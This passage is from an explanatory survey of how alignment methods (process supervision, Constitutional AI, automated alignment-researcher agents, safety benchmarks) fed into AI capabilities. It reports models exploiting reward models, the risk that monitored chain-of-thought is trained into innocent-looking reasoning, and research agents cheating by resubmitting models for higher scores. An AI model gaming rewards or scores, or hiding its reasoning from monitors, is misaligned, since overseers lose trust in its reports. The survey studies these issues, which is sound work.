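A separate model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems that the researchers had kept out of training. The process reward model's top-ranked solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model's choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

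These comparisons weren't entirely fair, because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers, so they could apply both kinds of feedback to the same solutions. Process supervision worked better with every amount of data they tried. A small amount of it did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which could explain DeepMind's result.

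Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer method is also more capable. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified the claim with "at least in the math domain".

Even with that limit, the claim goes beyond the experiment. The researchers deliberately did not use the reward model to train the generator, and they scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers. They showed that step labels produce a reward model that is better at picking out correct maths solutions, but they did not test whether a generator trained with it would be more honest or less likely to game its rewards. Outside analysts treated the result as a capability gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists process supervision among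 methods for improving already trained models, with a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision.

OpenAI's motive was also more mixed than DeepMind's. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, was a co-author, and the paper discusses alignment at some length. But Lightman belonged to the MathGen team, and later told TechCrunch, "We were trying to make the models better at mathematical reasoning" (quoted in Gizbot's *OpenAI Wants to Develop AI That Understands You Without Being Told*).

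### What OpenAI has said about o1

Some of the people who worked on process supervision also worked on o1. "Let's Verify Step by Step" has ten authors, and OpenAI lists four of them as "foundational contributors" to o1: Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever. The same list includes Jason Wei, of the chain-of-thought paper, and a Francis Song, whose name also appears on the DeepMind paper.

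There is much less evidence that they used the same method. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. It doesn't mention rewards for individual steps. On the 2024 AIME, a maths exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. With 1,000 attempts ranked by a "learned scoring function", o1 reached 93%. That function did the same job as the reward model in "Let's Verify Step by Step", but OpenAI didn't say whether it was trained on labelled steps.

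Lightman's account suggests that his group changed methods. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he recalled that the group had built various "bespoke systems" for maths. He said a model trained with the o1 method then outperformed all of them, and began to detect when it was stuck and backtrack. He didn't say whether the process reward model was one of those systems, or whether o1 used any part of it.

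Some supporters of process supervision took o1 as strong evidence that rewarding reasoning steps improves both safety and capability. They pointed to its much better resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI attributed this resistance to teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. *o1 a technical primer* notes that OpenAI has said little about the details. OpenAI's documents neither confirm nor rule out rewards for steps.

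OpenAI's policy on o1's chain of thought was also hard to reconcile with the original alignment argument. Ought and "Let's Verify Step by Step" favored rewarding reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI now wrote that it could not train compliance with its policies, or users' preferences, onto the chain of thought, because it wanted to monitor the model's unaltered thinking for signs of manipulation. A developer could still reward mathematically correct steps under this policy. But if training punishes suspicious-looking reasoning, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that the written steps need not match the computation inside the network.

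Chain-of-thought prompting is the most likely of anything in this section to have led to o1. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the o1 models as a specialised extension of that technique.

### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for final answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a comparable model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason from two automatic rewards, one for a correct final answer or code that passed its tests, and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format.

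The training algorithm, GRPO, is a simplified relative of PPO. For each question the model writes 16 solutions, and each solution's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every step in a right solution gets the same +1.73, even if the step is mistaken. Despite such crude feedback, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model began to re-examine its own work.

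DeepSeek's researchers list process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.
- A model in training learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model to prevent this costs computing and complicates the process.

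They add that their failures don't prove the approach can't work, and that process reward models are good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used one.

The final R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison. So even if OpenAI did reward steps, a competitor reached a similar level within about four months without doing so, and process supervision is unlikely to have saved much time. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that a model like o1 was possible, and its base model might have picked up examples of o1's reasoning from the internet. To check the second possibility, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small maths model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the same exam, compared with 7.9% for the standard version.

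DeepSeek also found a small alignment tax of the ordinary, positive kind. R1-Zero's reasoning mixed English and Chinese, which made it hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and performance fell slightly. OpenAI had claimed that one benefit of process supervision was reasoning that people can follow.

### Step-level rewards since R1

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, reports that DeepSeek's success made automatic checks of final answers more popular. Other researchers ran into the same difficulties with step rewards. A few months before R1 appeared, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that models trained with these rewards produced nonsense or added needless steps to their solutions. Limiting the rewards reduced the problem, though this was tested only on fairly small models.

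*Stop Summation* (2025) traces part of the problem to adding up the rewards for all the steps. A model can then earn reward by writing plausible thinking steps without ever attempting the solution. When each step's advantage was calculated differently, the model learned to put everything into one enormous step, leaving no separate steps to check. The paper proposes valuing a solution by its worst step instead of the sum. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many reward designs tried, across three model sizes and two datasets, succeeded. A reward that suited linear algebra was very different from one that suited logic.

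Theory also gives a reason to doubt that step labels are essential. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the length of the solution. The extra data needed might grow with the square of the number of steps, for example, but not exponentially. With a squared factor, learning from outcomes would take 10,000 times as much data for a 100-step solution, so step labels could still have a large practical advantage.

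Research on step rewards has continued because outcome rewards give no credit for the correct steps in a failed solution, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix*. They propose penalising a solution only from its first error onwards, which would spare steps 1 and 2 in the fraction example. Other developers check steps while a system is answering rather than during training, so a flawed checker cannot distort training. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) cites Lightman and colleagues in support of a checker that examines the arithmetic and sources behind answers to financial questions.

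Automatic answer checks work best where there is a definite answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's success without process rewards mainly to this, and says that outcome rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. Ought had wanted process supervision for work whose results are slow or hard to measure, but the maths experiments tested it on problems with definite answers, where it was least needed.

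### Whether a negative alignment tax is good news

Lightman and colleagues welcomed the gain in capability because it makes developers more likely to adopt the method. Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar argument for a low alignment tax. Supporters of this view often cite RLHF, which every leading developer adopted. They argue that, since companies will build more powerful systems anyway, alignment researchers should look for methods that make systems work better by making them safer.

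R1 shows a weakness in this argument. Process supervision had a negative alignment tax in 2023 only compared with the outcome supervision of the time. When DeepSeek found a cheaper way to train strong reasoning, it had no commercial reason to keep paying for step labels, whatever their value for safety. A company that adopts a safety method for its performance is likely to drop it when something else performs better.

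A developer can also keep the useful part of a method and leave out the rest. OpenAI's labellers judged whether each step was mathematically sound and made progress, not whether the model was being honest or might cause harm. A developer with no interest in alignment could use the same labels to build a stronger maths model.

Critics also object that making today's models more useful doesn't show progress on the hard part of alignment. Suppose a dangerous superhuman AI is 10 years away and a safe one is 15 years away. A method that brings both forward by two years improves every product in the meantime, so its alignment tax looks negative. But the safe AI still arrives five years after the dangerous one, which is now only eight years away. The method helps only if it brings safe AI forward by more than it brings dangerous AI forward.

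Process supervision is hard to apply to reasoning that people can't evaluate, and Uesato and colleagues recognised that it requires human understanding. A developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power use and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert. If a system reasoned better than any expert, nobody could reliably mark its steps, and results on school maths can't show how to supervise it. Uesato and colleagues suggested that people might judge such steps with help from other AI systems.

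## AI feedback and automated alignment researchers

By the end of 2022, Anthropic had begun using a training method in which an AI model replaces some of the human judges. The method grew out of Anthropic's efforts to build a chat assistant, work that the company presented as alignment research from the start.

### Anthropic's first assistants

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They started with models that could only continue a text. To turn one into an assistant, they put a 4,600-word prompt before each conversation. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, and the model carried on in the same manner.

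They called this alignment work because they wanted to study the whole problem directly. Most earlier research had dealt with specialised systems, single sub-problems or theory, and they thought language models were now capable enough that researchers no longer needed to limit themselves in this way. If the work succeeded, researchers would have a baseline to test on stronger systems. If it repeatedly failed, they would learn which difficulties were hardest and have a persuasive argument for more caution in building larger models.

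Ngo finds the description absurd. In *What just happened?* he argues that Anthropic invented an assistant so that it had something to make safe, rather than making an existing one safer. He is right about the order of events at Anthropic, since this assistant was a predecessor of Claude, the company's commercial chatbot. But other companies were also building assistants. Google was training its LaMDA model for dialogue at about the same time, and OpenAI was working on WebGPT. Ngo also credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, which limited the company's part in starting the commercial race.

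Askell and colleagues tested whether the prompt made models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters less capable. On two tests of writing Python functions, small models did worse with the prompt, but the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt reduced scores slightly at every size.

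A long prompt also takes up space and computing time in every conversation. Askell and colleagues avoided this with "context distillation", which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it:

loss = KL( p_start(text | prompt) ‖ p_new(text) )

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. Context distillation trains a model to predict text as if it had just read the prompt, which differs from training on the prompt itself. For example, if the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, context distillation makes the model assign a high probability to 64 as the start of its next text. Training on the list instead makes the model assign a higher probability to such lists, but doesn't make it start its next text with 64.

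The findings most useful to a capabilities researcher were about preference models, the reward models used in RLHF. Preference models did much better than imitation when answers ranged from poor to excellent, as summaries do, but hardly better when an answer was simply right or wrong. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that preferences beat imitation for summaries, and Askell and colleagues added a rule for when to expect this. Training preference models first on public data, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit, reduced the human feedback they needed later. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that such comparisons might help others improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety", but published them because they thought that understanding why these systems work was essential to making them safer.

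*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) replaced the prompt with RLHF. Some workers asked the assistant for help and chose the better of two replies, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers measured general ability on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. RLHF lowered the average scores of small models. It raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and made no difference when the prompt included some. This suggests that RLHF taught the large models to understand what they were being asked, which examples can also do, more than it taught them new facts.

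RLHF also made large models better at programming when they had already been trained on Python code, although the human feedback contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment training has "essentially no cost to performance" and called the gains "alignment bonuses". They noted that all their feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage. OpenAI had found that a much larger model, InstructGPT, did worse on some tests, but its tests included translation, so the results don't directly conflict.

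Two further results were practical for anyone using RLHF. During much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's KL divergence from its starting point, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. Retraining every week on feedback about the latest model worked better than training on one fixed dataset. In a controlled test with about 44,000 comparisons in each training set, workers clearly preferred the model trained on a mixture that included the newer feedback.

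### Constitutional AI

The assistant tended to evade sensitive questions because a flat refusal was the easiest way to score well. Workers trying to provoke it had marked only the worse reply, so it learned what to avoid but not what a good reply to a harmful request looked like.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to fix this without human labels about harm. They wrote 16 short principles for revising answers and another 16 for comparing them, and called such a list a constitution. They then trained the model in two stages.

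In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered requests meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to break into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then gave it a written instruction to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that the advice invaded the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they told it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the break-in. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each of 182,831 requests, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

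In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each request. A separate AI judge reads both, together with a principle such as one asking which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and chooses A or B. The researchers used the judge's probabilities as the label:

label for A = P(A) / ( P(A) + P(B) )

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label for A is 0.75, which records a preference without treating it as certain. In a variant, the judge reasoned in writing before choosing. This made it far too confident, so the researchers raised probabilities below 40% to 40% and lowered those above 60% to 60%. They then trained a preference model on the 182,831 AI judgements about harm and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness, and used it as the reward in ordinary RLHF. They called this second stage reinforcement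 learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than an equally helpful one trained on human labels, and it almost never evaded a question. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these workers to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, whereas the older model had learned from data that rewarded evasion. Better instructions to human labellers might have closed part of the gap.

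Other results cast doubt on how much the constitution contributed. The model's criticisms of its answers were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when asked to revise without criticising first. Using more principles didn't improve harmlessness scores in the first stage, though the researchers expected it to make answers more varied. With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative requests.

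The researchers said they wanted to find ways for AI to help supervise AI before systems become too capable for people to supervise alone. They said this would work only if the supervising model kept up with the abilities of the model it supervised and stayed aligned itself. They also wanted goals that people could read, since nobody can summarise tens of thousands of private labels.

Evaluators compared the helpfulness and harmlessness of Constitutional AI's results; it was not an experiment in raising capability. The method contributes to capabilities by making feedback cheap, because a developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite a principle instead of hiring people to label new data. The researchers expected it to work for many kinds of behaviour, perhaps including helpfulness. They acknowledged that it would also make it easier to train harmful systems and to release systems that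 people had barely observed.

Parts of the idea had already been published. Bai and colleagues call three earlier projects on self-criticism and written feedback very similar to their first stage, and say their principles resemble the rules DeepMind used for Sparrow. One of the three was an OpenAI project by Leike, Saunders, Wu and others, so the idea did not come only from Anthropic, but some of its other sources were also alignment researchers. In 2022, Google researchers were also training language models on selected answers that the models had generated themselves, to improve reasoning. Human labels were expensive, so developers had a clear commercial reason to try AI judges.

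### Later AI judges and written rubrics

Some later developers named Constitutional AI as their source. In 2023 Harrison Lee and co-authors at Google took up the term RLAIF and applied the method to summarization, where people liked the summaries about as much as those produced with RLHF. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in their December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released a month before R1, that they had used the constitutional AI approach for tasks without a definite answer, with the model's own votes as feedback. They credited the method with significantly better results on subjective evaluations. This is strong evidence of uptake, because a leading developer with no connection to Anthropic cited the method and reported a gain beyond avoiding harm.

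*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses an AI judge with instructions to check whether an answer is offensive or discriminatory, whether it aids a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gives "sensitive or consequential advice without modesty or care". Askell and colleagues defined harmlessness by the same points in 2021, in the same order and in nearly the same words, so the wording probably came from Anthropic, directly or through another paper. But borrowing a definition of harm doesn't show that anyone borrowed a training method.

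The link is less certain for the rubrics that developers began using in 2025 to extend reinforcement learning beyond maths and code. A rubric is a list of what a good answer should contain. Anisha Gunjal and co-authors at Scale AI, a data company, had an AI judge mark answers to medical and scientific questions against a rubric for each question, and used the marks as rewards. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had its Kimi K2 model compare its own answers to open-ended requests using written criteria. Both methods resemble the second stage of Constitutional AI, in which an AI judge applies a written standard and its verdict becomes the reward. The resemblance alone doesn't show that they were derived from Constitutional AI, because examiners have long used marking schemes, and anyone who wanted to reward essays the way R1's developers rewarded correct maths answers would soon have thought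 of using one.

In *What just happened?* Ngo suggests that grading tasks without a checkable answer may be the next big bottleneck in AI capabilities. Alignment researchers study the same problem under the name of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. Ngo predicts that most of their methods will be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much stronger ones. If so, capabilities would get most of the benefit. He also thinks Anthropic now relies on AI help so pervasively that it can't reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it, though this is an outsider's impression and he offers no direct evidence for it.

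### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI can also do the research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test of this with agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each research agent had to reduce one kind of bad behaviour in a small open model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four other agents first surveyed the literature, then five research agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum. Each repeatedly proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and another copy of Claude checked their code.

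The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks, which drops sharply if any one of them is neglected. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps gives 43%, while an ordinary average would give 63%.

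| Behaviour to reduce | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Saying what the model privately treats as false (deception) | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 79% |
| Helping with disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks) | 67% |
| Letting a person's group affect the text (social bias) | 60% |
| Revealing personal information | 57% |
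| Seeking power unnecessarily | 41% |
| Making claims the source doesn't support (hallucination) | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Giving in to a user's false belief (sycophancy) | 26% |

The agents' top methods also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

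The people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and note that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the human baseline. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, against an average of 20% for six human proposals, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The comparison shows that repeated trial and error beats a single untested idea, but it does not show that the agents have better judgement.

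Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. Most of the agents' own ideas weren't new. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on one published technique, in which a model trains on those of its own answers that don't flatter the user. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance.

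In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples. The scores came from an automated audit in which AI models invent scenarios and grade the behaviour, so AI judges also guided the training of a leading company's model. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours, so the result doesn't show that 2,400 examples could replace Anthropic's whole alignment procedure.

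The methods the agents found were not capabilities insights. Anthropic's summary says the methods improved safety without degrading capabilities, but the check could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The models' scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Scores on general knowledge held steady or rose in eight cases. These methods may therefore carry an ordinary, positive alignment tax.

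Chen and colleagues list other limits. Public benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the 28. The results also may not apply to alignment problems that nobody knows how to measure.

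### The dispute over automating alignment research

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that training a model to do alignment work is "obviously extremely similar" to training it to do capabilities work. Both require reading papers, forming hypotheses, writing code and interpreting experiments. He expects automating alignment research to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, much more than its supporters think. He adds that if companies had tried this a few years earlier, they might easily have invented reasoning models in the process.

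The August 2026 study doesn't test this forecast. Chen and colleagues gave alignment problems to a finished model. They did not train it to be a better researcher or measure whether anything they built would speed up capabilities research. A test would compare a model's performance on capabilities research before and after training on alignment research.

Some details of the study make the forecast more plausible. Little in the agents' working cycle is specific to safety, so a developer could replace the deception benchmarks with maths problems and keep most of the rest. Chen and colleagues published the code. They also found hints about how to organise such agents. On sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17% without the shared forum, and from 29% to 21% without the literature survey. Each figure comes from a single run, but if these findings hold up, they would be as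 useful for capabilities as for alignment.

Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, safety research must be automated to keep pace, and that future versions of Claude might align their stronger successors. It doesn't address Ngo's objection, but its argument suggests an answer. If companies are going to automate capabilities research anyway, leaving alignment research to people would put it further behind. This answer works well for studies that use an existing model, whose research skills are already available to everyone with access to it, but less well for training new models to be better researchers. It also takes the pace of automation as given, though Anthropic is one of the companies setting it.

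Chen and colleagues acknowledge that automated alignment research may progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to obtain. Their agents succeeded on problems with a clear score, which the team chose partly because an agent's mistakes would be visible. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and co-authors that an automated researcher could be dangerous on problems where people have to judge the work themselves, since its errors may go unnoticed. Aligning a system more capable than its supervisors is one such problem.

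## Benchmarks written by safety researchers

The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 study improved small models by trial and error, so they needed a score to identify which attempts had worked. Human developers need scores too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and it can advance capabilities without containing any new method. It gives developers a target and lets them compare two designs with little effort and keep the better one. If a program can do the marking, they can also train a model on the tasks or on similar new ones. Safety researchers have written several of the best-known benchmarks, including MATH, GPQA and METR's time horizon.

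### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is 7). Each problem has a difficulty level and a full solution. The final answer is in a standard format, so a program can mark a model's answer by checking for an exact match.

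Versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Six university students given an hour for 20 problems got between 8 and 18 right. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued. They concluded that the field would probably need new algorithms. But in June 2022 Google's Minerva reached 50% with 540 billion parameters, using extra training on scientific papers and maths web pages and a majority vote over many solutions. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a 500-problem subset, which left almost no room for later models to improve.

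MATH fails the test of motive for much the same reason as the GELU, which Hendrycks also co-developed. The paper's abstract and introduction present maths as a way to measure problem-solving and don't mention risks from AI. They are also openly aimed at improving models. The dataset includes 7,500 training problems and came with 23 gigabytes of easier exercises for pre-training. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on these exercises scored only 5.4% on MATH, but that was about the same as a version of GPT-3 130 times larger.

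There is clear evidence that a leading developer trained on MATH. In its work on process supervision, OpenAI trained reward models on solutions to MATH problems, including 4,500 problems from the original test set. That was a research project, so it doesn't show what OpenAI used to train its main products.

### GPQA

David Rein and co-authors published GPQA in November 2023 for safety research on scalable oversight. Experiments in this area need questions that the supervisor can't answer alone but somebody else can, so that the researcher can check whether the supervisor reached the right answer with an AI system's help.

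According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the test's 448 four-option questions. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, despite having internet access and spending more than 30 minutes per question. Experts in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they later identified. The hardest 198 questions form the Diamond set, on which GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out.

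Developers soon adopted GPQA for a different purpose, measuring scientific ability. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it recruited people with PhDs to answer the questions in GPQA's Diamond subset and reported that o1 outscored them. By early 2026, Google's best models scored above 90%.

This is good evidence that developers report GPQA scores, but weak evidence that they use the test to guide training. The Diamond set is too small to help much with that. If a model gets half of its 198 questions right, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, compared with 1.4 points for the 5,000 test problems in MATH. A developer could use GPQA to show a large advance, but would struggle to choose between two similar designs. After seeing what GPQA tests, a developer could still have bought thousands of similar questions from other experts, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

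### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its best-known measure rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) justifies the measure on safety grounds, because many companies have promised safeguards that depend on what their models can do, and somebody has to measure and forecast those abilities reliably. Rein was a co-author, and the paper credits Ngo with the idea of using working time to compare AI with people.

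The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Skilled people made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to each model's results:

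P(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time a task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Models' horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter than their horizons for 50% success, which implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the paper, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. With that β, it would succeed at 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of tasks that take just over nine hours.

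GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was two seconds, so the horizon had doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

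A company that wanted to automate its own research would be tempted to train its models for METR's tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that METR chose tasks that indicate whether AI could assist AI research, and that a program can score all of them, which suits reinforcement learning. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, says that the subjects of the tasks are public and that a developer could easily train on similar ones. Only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range that decided the leading models' scores that year. Most involved cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly trained its Codex models for such skills. The post does not claim that OpenAI did this to improve its place on METR's graph, since it had other reasons.

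METR's test is also awkward to use in everyday development. METR keeps some tasks private, runs each task six times, checks suspicious runs by hand and needs at least one or two weeks per model. The error bars for a single model are wide, and Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's score.

The graph could have a larger effect by attracting money. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, argues that the graph helps cause the trend it describes, as Moore's law did for computer chips. Chip companies invested to keep up with Moore's prediction because they expected their competitors to do so. The essay's best example is a January 2026 article by two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cited METR. The essayist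 also believes that AI companies try to raise their models' time horizons, but offers no evidence.

A reader replied that the graph came out in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the models that first established the trend. It could have sped up progress since then, and the horizon has been doubling faster. But when Kwa and colleagues looked only at models from 2024, the doubling time was already 143 days, so most of the acceleration came before the graph.

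Defenders of the measure add that if it mainly drove investment in capabilities, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic, and their leaked plans would mention particular time horizons. They also think the public and policymakers had more to learn from the graph than the companies, which already believed in rapid progress. The Sequoia article shows that investors found the graph persuasive, but not that they would have invested elsewhere without it.

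### Which safety benchmarks track general capability

In their 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues regard a popular benchmark as an implicit competition between developers. They worry that if a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, a developer can win by building a stronger model and call the result progress on safety. GPQA's path from oversight research to product announcements is an example of this.

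Ren and colleagues' capabilities score is a weighted sum of a model's results on 12 ordinary tests:

capabilities score = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + w₁₂ · z₁₂

Each z is the result on one test, rescaled so that every test has an average of 0 and the same spread. Each w is that test's weight. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and its older, smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86. MATH was one of the 12 tests, so a high MATH score raises a model's capabilities score by definition.

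To compare this score with a safety benchmark, they used the rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / ( n · (n² − 1) )

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighbours in a list of five swap places, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Ren and colleagues treated values below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that stronger models did worse.

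| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
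| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. Whether a benchmark does so can depend as much on its formula as on its subject. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, adds a penalty for miscalibration to a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the uncertainty penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model gets the better score. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with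 20.1% for calibration error alone.

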